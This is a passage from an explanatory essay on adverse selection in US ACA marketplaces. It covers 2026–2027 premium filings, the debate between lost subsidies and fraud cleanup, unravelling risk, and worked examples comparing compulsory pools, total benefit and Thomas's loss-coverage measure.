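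*Early Signals Suggest a Second Year of Double-Digit Marketplace Premium Increases*, by Pogue and Knapp, reviews 40 insurer filings from seven states and Washington, DC, and warns that they may not be typical. Many of the filings describe a smaller and sicker pool, higher payments to hospitals and doctors, greater use of care, and expensive drugs. Fallon Community Health Plan in Massachusetts attributes 3.3 percentage points of its proposed 25.7% increase to the effect of policy changes on its customers' average health. MVP Health Plan in Vermont expects the end of the enhanced credits to add $48 a month to claims per member.

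Most of these figures are forecasts by companies that need to justify higher premiums. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Vermont had firmer evidence because it looked at the past claims of people who had dropped their cover by February 2026. This is a good way to measure selection because it compares those who left with those who stayed before either group's behaviour could change.

The national figures allow an estimate of how healthy the leavers were. If 12% of customers left and this raised the average cost per customer by 4%, the leavers had cost about 30% less than average. That is substantial adverse selection, though the leavers still had considerable costs. The estimate is rough because the 4% comes from insurers' forecasts and the 12% covers only the marketplaces.

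Rising medical costs are also hard to separate completely from selection. KFF Health News' *Affordable Care Act Insurers Want More Premium Increases as Enrollment Sags* (2026) reports that several insurers are receiving claims for more intensive care than before. Hospitals and doctors may be using AI to find billing codes that pay more. Or the insurers' patients may be sicker, in which case some of the apparent rise in medical costs could be due to selection.

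#### Lost subsidies or less fraud

The Department of Health and Human Services instead attributes the fall in enrolment to a crackdown on improper and fraudulent registrations (Stonehill, 2026, *Obamacare Enrollment Falls by Nearly 3 Million in One Year*). KFF's Cynthia Cox replies that enrolment fell just as millions of people faced steep increases in what they had to pay.

If a broker enrolls someone without their knowledge, that person probably makes no claims and so looks perfectly healthy to the insurer. Removing such people from the records raises the average cost per customer even if no healthy person has decided to leave. Some of the 4 points could therefore come from cleaning up the records rather than from selection.

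Fraud is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fake registrations are easiest to hide when the credit covers the entire premium and nobody receives a bill, but people with incomes too high for any credit left at a high rate too. The differences between states are harder to interpret. Enrolment fell by 6% in states that run their own enrolment sites and by 15% in those that use the federal one. Some states with their own sites replaced part of the lost subsidy with their own money, but the two groups may also have had different amounts of fraud.

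#### Whether the marketplaces could unravel

The remaining tax credits work much like the promise that nobody will pay more than 18. If the benchmark plan costs $600 a month and a customer has to pay $200 based on their income, the credit is $400. If the premium rises to $680, the credit rises to $480 and the customer still pays $200. They may have to change plans to benefit fully, since the credit is based on the benchmark plan's premium rather than their own plan's.

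Unravelling can therefore happen mainly among people without credits. KFF expects more people to be without credits in 2027, because many lawfully present immigrants will lose eligibility for them and people who lose Medicaid under new work requirements won't qualify. Some healthier people in these groups may then go without insurance, which would raise premiums again. At least six insurers are also leaving marketplaces in 2027, according to Pogue and Knapp, and about 650,000 people will need new plans. Enrolment in most states continues until January 15, 2027, so it is too early to know how many people will leave.

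Premiums can respond quickly to a change in who may join a plan. Catastrophic plans, a small part of the market, cover little beyond very large bills and used to be mainly for people under 30. New federal rules open them to more people, and the insurer MVP proposed raising the premium for its Vermont plan by 109% because it expects the new customers to be much like those in its ordinary plans.

None of this shows that the marketplaces have passed a tipping point. A market with only one equilibrium would also lose customers when subsidies fall, and its premium would rise as healthier people left. The difference would show if Congress restored the enhanced credits for a year or two. Enrolment in a market with one equilibrium would rise while the credits lasted and fall again afterwards, whereas a temporary subsidy could permanently move a market with two equilibria to the larger pool. That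 would be better evidence than the website failures, because the same states would face the same rules before and after the temporary credits.

### Whether everyone should be in the pool

Full participation can produce a large total benefit and still leave most members worse off. With 40 high risks among the 100 people, a compulsory pool costs 30 each, so the 60 low risks each lose 11 compared with going uninsured. The high risks, who would otherwise pay 60, each save 30. In total, the high risks gain 1,200 and the low risks lose 660, for a net benefit of 540.

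The total doesn't show whether that transfer is fair. If the high risks were born with an illness and the low risks can afford to pay, many people would support it even at some loss. They might object if the low risks were young workers on low wages and the high risks were older people with savings. A tax-funded subsidy can spread the burden according to income, whereas a single premium charges everyone the same.

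Administration costs can make full participation inefficient as well as unfair. Suppose every policy costs 10 to run, which is 1 more than the benefit of covering a low risk. A pool of only the 20 high risks then has a net benefit of 480 − 200 = 280, while a pool of everyone has 1,200 − 1,000 = 200, so a fine that brought the low risks in would waste money. If a policy costs 5 to run, the net benefits are 380 and 700, and full participation is best again. A compulsory scheme may be cheaper to run than a voluntary market because it needs less advertising, but collecting fines also costs money.

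#### Covering more losses with fewer people

Thomas, whose work on demand elasticity suggested that markets with a single premium are often stable, argues that some adverse selection can be a good thing. He judges a market by its loss coverage, the share of the population's expected losses that insurance pays for. His example has 800 low risks with a 1% chance of a loss and 200 high risks with a 4% chance, which makes 16 expected losses a year. Half of each group buys insurance at its own fair premium. He then considers two possible results of a single premium.

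| | Risk-based premiums | Single premium, moderate selection | Single premium, severe selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risks who buy | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| High risks who buy | 100 | 150 | 125 |
| Premium, as a share of the sum insured | 1% and 4% | 2% | 2.15% |
| Expected losses covered | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Loss coverage | 50% | 56% | 44% |

With moderate adverse selection, the number of people insured falls from 500 to 450, as 100 low-risk people leave and 50 high-risk people join. Insurance nevertheless covers more losses, because each high-risk person is four times as likely to suffer one. Loss coverage falls only when selection is severe. Counting members can therefore be misleading if the aim is to help people who suffer losses.

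Total benefit gives the opposite ranking. Suppose each policy covers a loss of 100. The low risks who leave when the premium rises from 1 to 2 value cover at between 1 and 2, which is more than the 1 it costs to insure them. The high risks who join when the premium falls from 4 to 2 value cover at between 2 and 4, which is less than the 4 it costs to insure them. If willingness to pay is spread evenly within those ranges, each change reduces total benefit by 50.

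How to settle the disagreement depends on why a high risk would pay only 3 for cover that costs 4. If they have savings and could easily bear the loss, others have little reason to subsidise their insurance. If they are poor, 3 may be all they can afford, and their willingness to pay is then a weak guide to how much the cover would help them. Thomas's measure makes more sense in the second case, although it counts a lost dollar equally whoever loses it.

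His result also depends on some high risks refusing insurance at its fair premium. The 100-person example has no such people, and risk-based premiums would cover every loss there. With 20 high risks, a single premium drives out the low risks without attracting anyone new, and loss coverage falls to 60%.

Loss coverage isn't an argument against compulsory insurance either. In Thomas's example, compulsion would cover all 16 losses, far more than any of the voluntary markets. But its total benefit would be lower than that of risk-based premiums, because half the people in each group value cover at less than it costs to insure them.
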